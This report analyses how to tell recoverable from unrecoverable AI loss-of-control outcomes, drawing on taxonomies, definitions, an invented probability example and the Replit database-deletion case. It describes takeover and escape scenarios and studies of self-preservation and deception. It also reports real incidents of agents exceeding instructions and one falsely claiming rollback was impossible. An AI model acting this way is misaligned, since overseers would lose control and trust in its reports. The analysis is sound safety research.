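# The point of no return in AI catastrophe: telling recoverable from unrecoverable outcomes

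## The question, the basic terms and an example to test definitions on

In discussions of catastrophic risk from AI, the point of no return is the moment after which humans can no longer regain control over advanced AI systems or over their own future. Writers apply the phrase to imagined takeovers, forecasts and real incidents. Each use requires judging whether humans could still regain control, given what has happened so far.

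*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a framework for handling AI emergencies that first sorts cases by whether control can be regained. If regaining control would be extremely costly but possible, somebody needs a plan for containing the systems, removing the threat and rebuilding afterwards. If it would be impossible, such a plan is useless, and only work done beforehand could have helped. A government that wrongly believes the point of no return has passed will abandon a recovery it could have managed, while one that wrongly believes it still has time may put off a painful step until the step no longer works.

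Researchers disagree about how to locate the point of no return. Some ask whether recovery is still possible, others ask how likely it is, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo looks at how much people can still do to change the outcome. These approaches can give dates years apart for the same scenario. Comparing them requires a few clearly defined terms and a numerical example.

### When harm happens, when prevention ends and when people notice

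A catastrophe has at least three dates: the day the harm happens, the day people lose their last chance to prevent it, and the day they notice that something is wrong. Only the second is a point of no return. It is also the hardest to identify, because nothing visible has to happen that day.

A developer can lose the option of withdrawing an AI model months before anyone discovers that the model is dangerous, while the harm is still preventable. A model's weights are the numbers that it learned in training and that determine what it does. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them. Hosting sites can remove their copies, but anyone who has already downloaded the file still has it. The report also warns that dangerous capabilities may go undetected until a model is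 in use. Suppose that a developer publishes a model's weights in January, that outside researchers discover in April that the model is very good at breaking into hospital networks, and that a criminal group uses it to do so in September. The release became irreversible in January, when nothing looked wrong, but the attack was still preventable then and in April, because the hospitals could have repaired their networks. The last chance to prevent the harm came some time after the discovery in April and before the attack in September.

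For loss of control, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe a similar gap. They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough access, permissions and capability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be a conflict between the system's goals and human intentions, or an ordinary malfunction. No one has been harmed at that stage, and they think testing, monitoring and emergency plans might still keep the trigger from having its effect. A society in a state of vulnerability therefore has reason to worry about a coming point of no return but has not yet passed it.

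Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, draw on safety engineering, which distinguishes hazards from losses. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to a loss, such as injury, death or collapse. Most writers treat lost control as a hazard. Barrett and colleagues also report a dissenting view that losing control over an AI system is already a harm, whatever follows. On that view the harm happens earlier, so even the date of the harm, which seems the easiest to determine, depends partly on what one counts as harm.

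The dates need not come in any particular order. Gruetzemacher notes that some losses of control could run faster than human decision-making, and that people might not detect them in time for certain containment measures. Such an incident could start, become irreversible and do its damage before people began to respond. In a slow slide into dependence on AI systems, people could see the damage early and complain about it for years, and for much of that time they could still reverse it. So we can't be sure whether there is still time to act just from whether people are alarmed.

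### Existential catastrophe and permanence

The gravest outcomes that people associate with a point of no return are existential catastrophes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the standard definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable future development. An existential catastrophe occurs if the threat comes true. Both outcomes are permanent, extinction by its nature and the destruction of potential because the definition requires it.

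He had drawn much the same line a decade earlier. *Existential Risks* (2002) distinguishes "endurable" disasters from "terminal" ones. Endurable disasters may be hugely destructive, but people can recover from them or learn to live with them. Terminal disasters annihilate their victims or cripple them irreversibly. His examples of terminal outcomes for a single person include death and a lifetime prison sentence. The prison sentence is terminal because the prisoner, though alive and perhaps even comfortable, permanently loses the kind of life he could have hoped for.

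Toby Ord, also a philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His definition implies permanence without using the word. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) says that losing this potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures", of which he distinguishes three: a world without humans, a world in which civilisation has collapsed and cannot recover, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilisation continues in a terrible form. He does not include a collapse that people eventually recover from. *Existential catastrophe*, a reference entry on the effective altruism community's EA Forum, explicitly classes a worldwide but reversible collapse as a global catastrophe, not an existential one. This report calls such a collapse a recoverable catastrophe.

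Extinction would be far easier to recognise than a broader category of catastrophe, but Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that speaking only of extinction would leave out cases that the people who study these risks fear about as much. Her examples are a nuclear war or pandemic after which the survivors live at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, a totalitarian regime that uses technology to take permanent control of the whole world, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. If these outcomes were not permanent, they would be terrible periods of history from which later generations could recover.

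If an existential catastrophe has to be permanent, it is hard to identify one soon after it happens, as Greaves explains for the case of a takeover. Suppose that a regime seizes the whole world with the help of AI and looks certain to last. If "existential catastrophe" refers to an event's actual effects over the whole future, someone writing shortly afterwards cannot know that the term applies, however natural it would be to use it. Most of the loss would come in later centuries, and the regime might fall after twenty years. Greaves also considers definitions based on the loss an observer should expect at the time, which can be applied without waiting. Under either kind of definition, anyone who calls a recent event an existential catastrophe is predicting that nobody will manage to undo it.

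A permanent loss of control also differs from an existential catastrophe. Gruetzemacher expects cases in which humans could never regain control to vary in severity, and says they would not always end in extinction or catastrophe. Greaves points out that the replacement of humans by other beings, including artificial ones, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors have the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. Ord also allows for this. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he explains that he does not mean the word "humanity" to exclude the value of our successors. So "humans can never regain control" and "the future has lost most of its value" are separate claims, and a scenario can support one better than the other.

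### Two official definitions of loss of control

Two official documents define loss of control, and they differ on whether it has to be hard to undo. One is the European Union's code for companies that build general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists loss of control among four risks that every signatory must consider, and describes it as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It adds that this might happen through, for example, deception, self-replication or resistance to having goals changed. The definition does not specify whether humans could regain the ability. Elsewhere, the code mentions harm that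 is difficult or impossible to reverse only as one of several features that may contribute to a risk being systemic.

The International AI Safety Report uses a stricter definition. Its first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The main text of the 2026 edition instead describes regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible". That edition's glossary keeps the old wording, as does *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

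A small example shows the difference between the Code and the 2025 report, which Stix and colleagues had already noted. Suppose that an AI agent in a company's data centre stops obeying the shutdown command, and that after two hours an engineer cuts the power to its machines. For those two hours humans could not reliably shut the model down, which fits the Code's description of loss of control. Under either wording of the International AI Safety Report, the incident was not a loss of control, because there was an obvious and easy way to regain control.

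A larger incident shows how the 2026 report's main text and glossary differ. Suppose agents have spread so widely through a country's computers that the only way to stop them is to switch off the national power grid for a month. The case falls under the main text because regaining control would be extremely costly. Read strictly, the glossary excludes it, because there is a clear path to regaining control, even though it is a terrible one. "No clear path" also doesn't mean "impossible", since a way back may exist that nobody has found yet.

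Gruetzemacher builds on the 2026 wording and makes the boundary between "extremely costly" and "impossible" the first division of his framework. That boundary is close to the one between recoverable and unrecoverable outcomes, but the definition as a whole covers both sides of it. Other authors use the term even more broadly. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from publicly available information, notes that a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails is technically a case of loss of control. The paper also notes that earlier writers treated loss of control as a threshold that a system either crosses or does not, while more recent ones, including Stix and colleagues, distinguish degrees. A statement that humans "lost control" of a system therefore doesn't establish whether they could regain it.

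### An example with invented numbers

The rest of this discussion uses the following example to test different definitions on the same case. A laboratory builds AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents are misaligned, meaning that their goals conflict with what their developers, their users or society intend. Over two and a half years, they spread through an economy. The numbers in the example are invented and don't come from any study, survey or model.

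Each figure is the percentage chance that humans keep or regain control of the agents. Control here means the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it, as defined in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| Month | What has happened | Best-response chance | Expected chance | If the lab alone does its best | If one government alone does its best |
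|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agents are ready; deployment has not begun | 99 | 80 | 97 | 90 |
| 6 | Wide deployment | 95 | 60 | 75 | 85 |
| 12 | Copies run outside the lab | 80 | 35 | 37 | 60 |
| 18 | Vital services depend on the agents | 50 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| 24 | The agents protect their own data centres | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 30 | Open takeover | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the row for month 12, copies of the agents are running on machines that the lab does not own. If all humans did the best thing open to them from then on, they would have an 80 per cent chance of keeping or regaining control. This is the best-response chance. They probably won't do the best thing, because they may not know about the copies or may quarrel over who should pay for a shutdown. The expected chance, given what they are likely to do, is 35 per cent. The last two columns show the chance if one actor does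 its best and everyone else acts as expected. If that actor is the lab, the chance is 37 per cent, because the trouble now comes mostly from copies the lab cannot switch off. If it is one government, the chance is 60 per cent.

In every row, the best-response chance is the highest figure, and no figure is lower than the expected chance. This is always true because an actor who does its best cannot do worse than it would have done anyway, and the best that all actors can do together is at least as good as the best that any one of them can do alone.

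The table follows a single path on which things go badly, and is not a prediction that events will take it. Each row assumes that events have got that far. The 80 per cent in month 0 is an average over all the ways the story might continue, most of which end well and never reach the lower rows. If the forecaster's probabilities are consistent, the values for all the situations possible at month 6, weighted by how likely each situation is, must average 80 per cent. The situation in the month 6 row has a value of 60 per cent and none can have more than 100, so the probability of reaching that row is at most one half. By the same reasoning, the probability at month 0 of reaching the open takeover of month 30 is at most about one in five.

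## Describing the loss: how severe it is and how hard to stop

The percentages in the example give the chance that humans keep or regain control of the agents, but not what is lost if humans fail. Anyone judging a scenario has to describe that loss before asking whether people could recover from it. The description should separate how severe the harm is from how hard it is to stop.

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describe a loss of control on two scales, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people it affects and how badly. Persistence is how difficult the harm is to interrupt. Interrupting it can require both preventing the AI system from doing anything else harmful and halting the process it has already started. For example, switching off a system that has released a virus does not stop the virus.

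Harm with low persistence can be stopped, but people may be unable to repair the damage already done. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, which leaves the fallen ones down. A malfunction that kills ten thousand people in an hour and then ends has low persistence, even though the deaths are permanent.

### Deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control

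Stix and colleagues sort events into three degrees. "Deviation" covers events that do a little harm and are easy to contain. In one of their real examples, a coding agent wiped a production database after its user had told it to change nothing. In another, OpenAI's agent Operator bought a product when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest one. They don't count deviations as loss of control proper, although the EU's definition, read literally, would include them.

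"Bounded loss of control" covers events that cause great damage and are difficult, but possible, to contain. One example is a scenario by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux, in which a cybersecurity AI locks human administrators out of critical systems across the United States and treats every attempt to shut it down as a threat. Hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI persists in firmware and backups, and recovery is slow.

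"Strict loss of control" refers to events that are both maximally severe and permanent, and human extinction is the main case. A permanent loss that leaves most people alive and fairly comfortable doesn't clearly fit this scheme. It isn't bounded, because nobody can end it, and whether it is maximally severe depends on how bad one thinks it is for people to lose their say over the future.

### Where the boundaries come from

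Stix and colleagues based the taxonomy on a review of 130 works, including academic papers, think tank reports and government publications. They looked for passages that explain in some detail how an AI system brings about a bad outcome, and kept those that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, which left 40 scenarios. They then kept only the 12 scenarios with outcomes specific enough to estimate their cost in money. They took some costs from existing estimates for similar disasters. In one scenario, an AI helps terrorists release biological weapons around the world, and Stix and colleagues assigned it the cost of COVID-19, about $14.4 trillion.

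Stix and colleagues set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage. They based it on a 2011 exercise in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies set thresholds for events of national importance. The highest economic threshold was $1 billion, for cyberattacks on data, and the $1.4 billion figure is that amount adjusted for inflation.

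Stix and colleagues set the top of their scale at $550 trillion, slightly more than the $543.5 trillion they estimate human extinction would cost. That estimate is the average of $487 trillion, the total wealth of the world, and $600 trillion, which the jurist Richard Posner calculated by valuing each life at $50,000. They found no published figure for an existential catastrophe and say that their upper boundary is only illustrative.

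The scale runs logarithmically from 0 to 100 for damage between one dollar and $550 trillion, so each tenfold increase in damage adds about 7 points. The $1.4 billion boundary is at 62. Stix and colleagues put the damage from a pandemic that kills between 25 and 35 per cent of the world's population at $120 trillion, which scores between 95 and 96 by their formula. The difference between a world with more than five billion survivors and a world with none is therefore less than five points. That difference matters more than everything lower on the scale to someone who wants to know whether humanity could recover.

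Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. None fell below the lower boundary. Stix and colleagues conclude that writers on loss of control mostly have bounded events in mind. The sample is small, though, and limited to scenarios that could be given a price. They acknowledge that extinction is unusually easy to price, and they excluded human disempowerment because it is too uncertain. They don't estimate how likely any of the scenarios is.

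### One estimate for both scales

Stix and colleagues argue that economic damage can stand in for both severity and persistence. Disasters that hurt more people cost more, and they cite research on blackouts, heatwaves and recessions as evidence that disasters that take longer to stop also tend to cost more. The scenarios rarely contain enough detail to estimate the cost of persistence separately, so Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both scales, which they think are close to equivalent for these 12 cases.

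As a result, every scenario in their plot lies on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The plot could not show a loss that is severe but easily stopped, or mild but lasting, even if the literature described many of both. So it isn't evidence that severity and persistence go together.

Two of the scenarios show the problem. In one, an AI system hacks into other computers to run copies of itself, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to approve its work. It harasses people online and empties their bank accounts if they try to stop it. Stix and colleagues put the cost at $3 billion, based on the money stolen, which places the scenario at 64 on both scales, barely above the lower boundary. (A note in their paper conflicts with this, giving $30 billion as the lowest cost of any scenario plotted.) Yet a system that copies itself and attacks its opponents should be one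 of the hardest to stop.

The other scenario concerns an email assistant that gradually makes people anxious about writing to each other and quick to take offence. It takes years for everyone to notice. The $6.3 billion price covers one year of extra medical costs in the United States. Fifty years of harm at that rate would cost $316 billion and raise the score from about 66 to 78. The harm would also rank higher on the severity scale, although no more people would be suffering at any one time.

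Money is an especially poor measure of the damage when people lose influence without losing income. The philosopher Leonard Dung defines permanent disempowerment as any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future, and he thinks extinction is its most likely form. Stix and colleagues assign his scenario the same monetary cost as extinction. But if AI systems made all the important decisions while the economy grew and people lived well, the damage measured in lost output might be zero.

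Severity and difficulty of stopping are better rated separately, even if the ratings are rough. In month 12 of the invented example, the agents may have hurt hardly anyone, so severity is low. But copies are running on machines that the lab doesn't own, which makes them much harder to stop. If the damage so far came to less than $1.4 billion, this would count as a deviation under a price-based classification, even though the expected chance of keeping or regaining control has already fallen to 35 per cent.

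Even careful readers of the taxonomy can mix up its categories. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review of experimental studies, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) describe bounded loss of control as high in severity and low in persistence. But Stix and colleagues, whose taxonomy it is, define such events as difficult to contain. This matters for emergency planning because a government that expects low persistence will prepare for a much shorter response.

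### Three kinds of disempowerment

A severity rating also depends on what people lose. In a takeover, they may lose power more than lives or money. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes three forms of this loss of power, any of which could in principle be temporary.

Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people, where power is the ability to get people to do things they otherwise wouldn't. Power over someone isn't always illegitimate. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, but with the players' consent and for their good. He also distinguishes having power from using it, and focuses on cases where AI systems use it.

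Bales describes how domination could end without a human victory. An AI system has a reason to control people if it can use their labour or if they threaten it. A weak system can't control them and a very strong one may not need to, so domination is most likely in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two. A system that keeps improving might pass through this zone, dominating people for a while and then leaving them alone. It could still dominate them again at any time, and if domination includes unused power, it would not have ended.

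Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build good lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food and shelter or form social ties. AI systems might cause it without giving anyone orders, simply by taking the resources that people need. This route doesn't depend on the Goldilocks zone, because a system could have reason to take the land and energy even if the people on the land were useless and harmless to it. Incapacitation could be temporary if someone stopped the systems while enough people, farmland and knowledge remained to start again, but it would be permanent if the systems had already made the planet uninhabitable.

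Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over how civilisation develops. It becomes permanent disempowerment if people survive but never regain significant influence over their future. People could in principle reverse disenfranchisement, for instance by taking back decisions they had handed to AI systems. But by then those systems may have made choices whose effects would remain, such as which technologies to build or who owns what.

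People can lose their influence over civilisation without losing their ability to live well. Bales imagines humanity keeping most of the Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy and build a civilisation there in which humans have no say. The systems might leave the Earth alone out of some small concern for people, or because humans had weapons destructive enough to make an attack too risky. Bales leaves open whether this should count as disempowerment. If it does, the loss could be permanent even though daily life stayed pleasant, and a single measure of severity couldn't capture both facts.

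### Why a takeover might last

Most catastrophes, including pandemics and wars, eventually end and leave the survivors free to rebuild. AISafety.info's *Defeat may be irreversibly catastrophic*, part of an online introduction to AI safety, argues that pandemics and even nuclear wars would probably leave part of civilisation alive to recover, whereas an AI system that had taken over for its own long-term purposes would go on shaping the world to suit them. The system would also have a reason to stop people from recovering, because they might build a rival AI.

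An AI takeover differs from a pandemic because the AI system can respond to recovery efforts. If survivors build a secret data centre, the system can look for it, destroy it and make the next one harder to build, whereas a virus doesn't close a power station that survivors of a pandemic have reopened.

An AI system's continued opposition doesn't by itself make a takeover permanent, however. If people have a constant 2 per cent chance of regaining control each year, they have an 87 per cent chance of succeeding within a century and are almost certain to succeed eventually. But if the AI system keeps improving its defences, so that the 2 per cent chance shrinks by a tenth every year, the chance that people ever succeed is only about 18 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument for permanence depends on the AI system closing off opportunities faster than people find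 new ones.

So the argument assumes that the AI system will keep goals that give it a reason to hold on to power, and that it will stay stronger than anyone who might take that power away.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* points out that death has always limited how long a set of values or a power structure can survive. Rulers die, and new generations eventually bring new values. Digital minds don't age, and they can copy themselves exactly and move to new hardware, so their values could persist indefinitely. This explains how an AI system could keep the same goals for a very long time, but it doesn't show that those goals would require ruling anyone.

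Bales argues that a trading system whose goal is to make ever more money, with no limit on when or how, has a reason to seek control of as much as possible. A system whose only goal is to give good advice on one trade within the next minute has very little reason to do so. He considers it an open empirical question which kind of goal AI systems will have. Narrow goals don't guarantee safety, though, because many systems with such goals might together take over a great deal, or might agree to seize control jointly if that were easy enough.

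Bales also gives reasons to doubt that force would be an AI system's best option. People who are attacked may retaliate, using whatever AI systems they still control. If several powerful AI systems were competing, humans might ally with some of them against others. A system that wanted human labour, or wanted to keep people from becoming a threat, might therefore do better by trading with them. These objections are strongest early on, while humans still have something to offer and some ability to fight back, and they weaken as the gap in capability grows. The stronger side can also use trade to gain power over the weaker one.

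The disagreement is sharper about what happens once people are no longer a threat. AISafety.info notes that they would by then be extremely easy to kill, while Bales notes that an AI system would have little reason to control them. Both could be true, and the outcome depends on whether the system wants the resources that people live on. Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems turn out to be vastly more capable than humans and to have unlimited ambitions, but he considers the existing arguments that they will be like this speculative.

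Even if a takeover is permanent, the people living under it may not know. In a case Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship takes over the world, and a resistance movement forms in the reasonable hope of overthrowing it. Advanced AI has made the regime impossible to remove, but only its inner circle knows this. Whether the regime lasts depends on the strength of its defences, so a hopeful resistance is weak evidence that the loss is temporary.

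Researchers have begun to test whether today's AI systems have the traits that would make them hard to stop. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties, including self-preservation, strategic deception and self-replication. They focused on systems that seek power, because a system that resists correction is "qualitatively harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably". Three authors separately judged whether each study's test measured the right property and covered all of it, and whether the results would hold outside the laboratory.

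The reviewers conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They give self-preservation and strategic deception the same rating. The two available studies of self-copying pointed in opposite directions. None of the 19 studies did well on whether its results would hold in real use, and the reviewers suspect that researchers can't responsibly run realistic tests of the most dangerous properties. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so even the newest were more than a year old when it appeared. The review gives some support to the idea that an AI system might resist attempts to stop it. The eight properties it covers don't include the ability to stay ahead of humanity for centuries, which the argument for a permanent takeover also needs.

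### Enormous harm that ends

A loss can also be about as severe as extinction and still be temporary. Under one definition that Greaves considers, an event is an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, measured as the value that immediate, painless extinction would destroy. The loss does not separately have to be permanent, so a short period of suffering could qualify if it was on an astronomical scale.

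Suppose that an AI system creates an immense number of digital minds, which suffer for ten years. Humans then regain control and end the suffering, and from then on the future goes as well as it would have gone anyway. Suppose also that the ten years were bad enough to cancel out 60 per cent of that future's value. Greaves suggests that one might set the "large fraction" at 90 per cent, but that 50 would also be reasonable. The ten years would count as an existential catastrophe under the 50 per cent threshold but not under the 90 per cent one.

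The threshold makes no difference under Bostrom's definition. Humanity regained its long-term prospects, so its potential was not permanently destroyed, and the ten years of suffering were a recoverable catastrophe. They may still have been far worse than a mild takeover that never ends, even though humans passed a point of no return only in the takeover.

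## Saying what would count as recovery

The recovery in the case of the suffering digital minds was more complete than most would be. People might stop an AI system from doing more damage but never get their hospitals working properly again, or they might rebuild everything and still be unable to switch the system off. Two people who agree on the facts of such a case can disagree about whether humanity recovered, because they mean different things by "recovered".

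### Four levels of recovery

| Level | What is true once people reach it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Harm stopped | Neither the AI systems nor anything they set in motion is doing further harm | Count new deaths, injuries and losses for long enough to catch delayed ones |
| Control regained | Humans can again direct the systems, or at least shut them down | Give orders to every known copy, including the order to stop, and search for unknown copies |
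| Services restored | Institutions and services such as courts, hospitals and power grids work about as well as before | Compare their performance with earlier records, once emergency aid has ended |
| Prospects restored | Humanity's long-term prospects are close to what they were | Estimate which futures are still open and how likely they are, and compare with the time before the event |

Some of these checks are much harder than others. Counting deaths mostly takes good records. Testing control is harder, because a system planning to escape later might obey throughout testing. Nobody can observe humanity's long-term prospects, so any claim to have restored them rests on a forecast.

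The persistence scale that Stix and colleagues use covers only the top row, since people can stop harm from spreading without repairing the damage already done. Harm can also stop because nobody is left to hurt. The end of harm is therefore a poor definition of recovery on its own.

People can reach the levels in a different order from the table. In month 18 of the invented example, vital services depend on the agents and may be running very well, while the expected chance of keeping or regaining control is down to 10 per cent. If people then managed to switch off every agent, they would regain control but lose the services.

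Of the four levels, a point of no return concerns only control, and an existential catastrophe concerns only long-term prospects. Someone who calls a wrecked health system "unrecoverable" may be right without having shown anything about control or long-term prospects.

### What has to return for humans to be in control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which is broader than being able to shut down an AI system. The definition excludes goals that will come about whatever anyone does, so nobody controls the sunrise. In the paper's example, a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry. By the same reasoning, people who have defeated a rogue AI system may still be unable to get what they need. The definition also means that humans can lose control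 without any AI system gaining it, if the disruption is bad enough.

Chin and colleagues identify four things that an individual, an organisation or humanity as a whole must have to be in control. These four make a fairly practical list of what has to be restored after a loss of control.

Recovery requires that people can set goals and change them when circumstances change. A government that can't meet because an AI failure has cut its communications has temporarily lost this ability. People could also give up this ability willingly. Chin and colleagues point to a small but growing movement that wants AI systems to take humanity's place, and think such an ideology might gain support. If it did, there might be nobody trying to recover.

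To recover, people also need to be able to detect problems, decide how to respond and carry out their decisions. They did this with the ozone layer when scientists detected the thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the bans took effect. All three abilities are necessary. If officials can issue orders to the power grid but learn about its condition only from the AI system they are trying to replace, they can't tell whether their orders are working.

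The loop needs enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it, which Chin and colleagues call "requisite variety", a term from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. A heating system that copes with an ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and argue that only what it will do counts. A boiler that could heat the house in a blizzard won't do so if someone has set it never to run at full power. The gap between the best-response chance and the expected chance in the invented example likewise comes from things people could do but probably won't.

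Finally, the parts of a large system must work toward roughly the same goals. A delivery company loses control of its deliveries if a driver steals the truck, even though the driver still controls the truck. After an AI emergency, a government might have working ministries and plenty of computers and still fail to meet this condition if the software the ministries run on keeps pursuing its own aims.

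The definition has a weakness as a standard of recovery. It counts people as in control if they can achieve plausibly attainable goals, and Chin and colleagues let what is plausible depend on the context and on whoever sets the goals. After a takeover, very few goals would be plausible. People who had learned to want only what the AI systems allowed them might set modest goals, achieve them every time, and so count as in control under the definition. Avoiding this result requires comparing the goals people can achieve now with those they could achieve before the loss.

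### What makes a loss of control recoverable

Chin and colleagues regard most losses of control as ordinary events. A truck driver who skids on a wet road may straighten out and arrive on time, or may have a fatal crash. They borrow from the mathematics of stability, which distinguishes disturbances that die away from those that grow. They argue that a loss of control caused by AI may be recoverable, but only if something at every relevant level can absorb the failure, reset and rebuild.

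The *Titanic*, for example, could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, according to Chin and colleagues, but the iceberg opened five, and the crew could not save the ship after that. With enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, however, nearly everyone would probably still have reached New York. A loss that was unrecoverable for the ship could therefore have been recoverable for the passengers. The example also suggests that "every relevant level" is too strict, because good provision at one level can make up for a total loss at the level below.

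Recovery can depend on something that has to be in place before the disaster, as lifeboats have to be on board before a collision. For AI, that is often human skill. Chin and colleagues cite randomised trials by Liu and others in which people worked on problems with an AI assistant until the researchers withdrew it without warning. On fractions, they then solved 57 per cent of the test problems, against 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant. This suggests that switching the AI off doesn't immediately return people to where they started, though we can't infer from an experiment with fractions whether a country could relearn how to run its ports.

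The payments company Klarna let an AI system take over much of its customer service and reported that the system did the work of 700 people. Service in unusual cases then got worse, and the company's chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire staff. Klarna could reverse course because it could still hire people who knew how to do the job. If every company had made the same change twenty years earlier, there might have been no such people left to hire.

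Attempts to regain control can also do more damage than the original loss. Chin and colleagues imagine a government whose AI monitoring system on a tense border starts making too many errors. The government sends in a battle-ready force while engineers repair the system, the neighbouring state takes this for an attack, and a fixable technical fault leads to war. Having a way to regain control therefore doesn't settle whether the loss is recoverable at the other levels, because that also depends on what the attempt would destroy.

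These conditions come from a conceptual argument, and Chin and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate it. Nobody has tested whether the conditions predict which losses people recover from.

### A small real case: the deleted Replit database

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes to the live systems. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Most of the other details come from Lemkin's posts.

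When Lemkin asked the agent about restoring an earlier version of the database, known as a rollback, it told him that this was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. He described this in a 19 July post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback feature as reversing database changes.

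The agent was therefore wrong about whether the loss was recoverable, though it is less clear why. Fortune reports that Lemkin thought the agent might have made up the answer or might not have known what options there were. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* repeats the mistake by describing Lemkin as having no way to roll back the changes, although the same article reports Masad's statement that the company had backups.

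The deletion was over almost at once, so there was no continuing harm to interrupt. The rollback restored the data, but Lemkin still didn't have an agent that reliably followed his instructions. According to The Register, he posted on 20 July that there was no way to enforce a freeze in tools like Replit, and seconds later the agent broke the freeze again.

Whether he had regained control by then depends on what counts as control. He could stop using the agent at any time, and Stix and colleagues, discussing what appears to be the same incident, describe regaining control as simple. But he couldn't reliably direct it, which is also part of the EU's definition. Replit's later changes mostly addressed this problem. Masad announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not touch the code. He also promised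 to improve the rollback system. The incident never threatened humanity's long-term prospects.

In Chin and colleagues' terms, Lemkin still had his goal and the capacity to achieve it, since an earlier version of the data existed. His trouble was with sensing, because he had to rely on the agent for information about the damage it had caused. He told Fortune that if he had known better, he would have challenged what the agent told him. A government could face the same problem on a much larger scale if it had to ask the AI system running its power grid whether the grid could be restarted without the AI. A false "no", whether deceptive or mistaken, might persuade the government to give up too early.

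### Control regained by a small group

Suppose that AI systems escape everyone's control, and that a dozen officials later find a way to command them and keep it to themselves. The harm stops. This ends the loss of control as the International AI Safety Report defines it, because the systems no longer operate outside *anyone's* control. The EU's definition refers to "humans" without specifying how many, so control by a dozen people ends the loss of control under that definition too. The officials might well get the hospitals working again.

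Chin and colleagues insist on always asking who is in control and at what level. They note that a government can use AI to strengthen its control at the expense of its people. Its officials can then set and achieve goals, but the rest of humanity may have no more say than it had under the AI systems.

Whether long-term prospects have recovered depends largely on whether anyone can remove the officials. Chin and colleagues treat regular elections, and ways of removing leaders between elections, as part of a democratic society's capacity to correct its mistakes. If such means survive, the officials' rule may be one stage of a longer recovery. If nobody can ever remove them and they rule terribly, Ord would call the result an unrecoverable dystopia, even if the AI systems behave well. The officials would presumably call it a recovery. A permanent ruling group that governed kindly would be harder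 to classify, because it is hard to say how bad it is for people to live well without influence.

### Recovery that depends on other AI systems

People might need other AI systems to defeat rogue agents and keep them from coming back. This could still count as recovery for Chin and colleagues, whose account doesn't require humans to control AI systems directly. In their account, recovery depends on whether people can still set and achieve goals, and whether the defending systems' aims fit with theirs.

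A stricter standard would require that people be able to change or switch off the defenders. If they could do so and replace the defenders with something else, they have regained control in every sense. If switching off the defenders would let the rogue agents back in within a day, people can't safely do it. That might still be far better than the situation before, but people's control would depend on the defenders staying loyal, which nobody can easily check.

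The defenders may also share the weakness that caused the first disaster. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88 per cent of the market for large language models that businesses connect to their own software. They warn that models with similar designs and overlapping training data are likely to make the same mistakes. A claim of recovery would be more convincing if another company had built the defender on different principles, or if workers could run essential services for a while without either system.

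### Survival with greater vulnerability to the next shock

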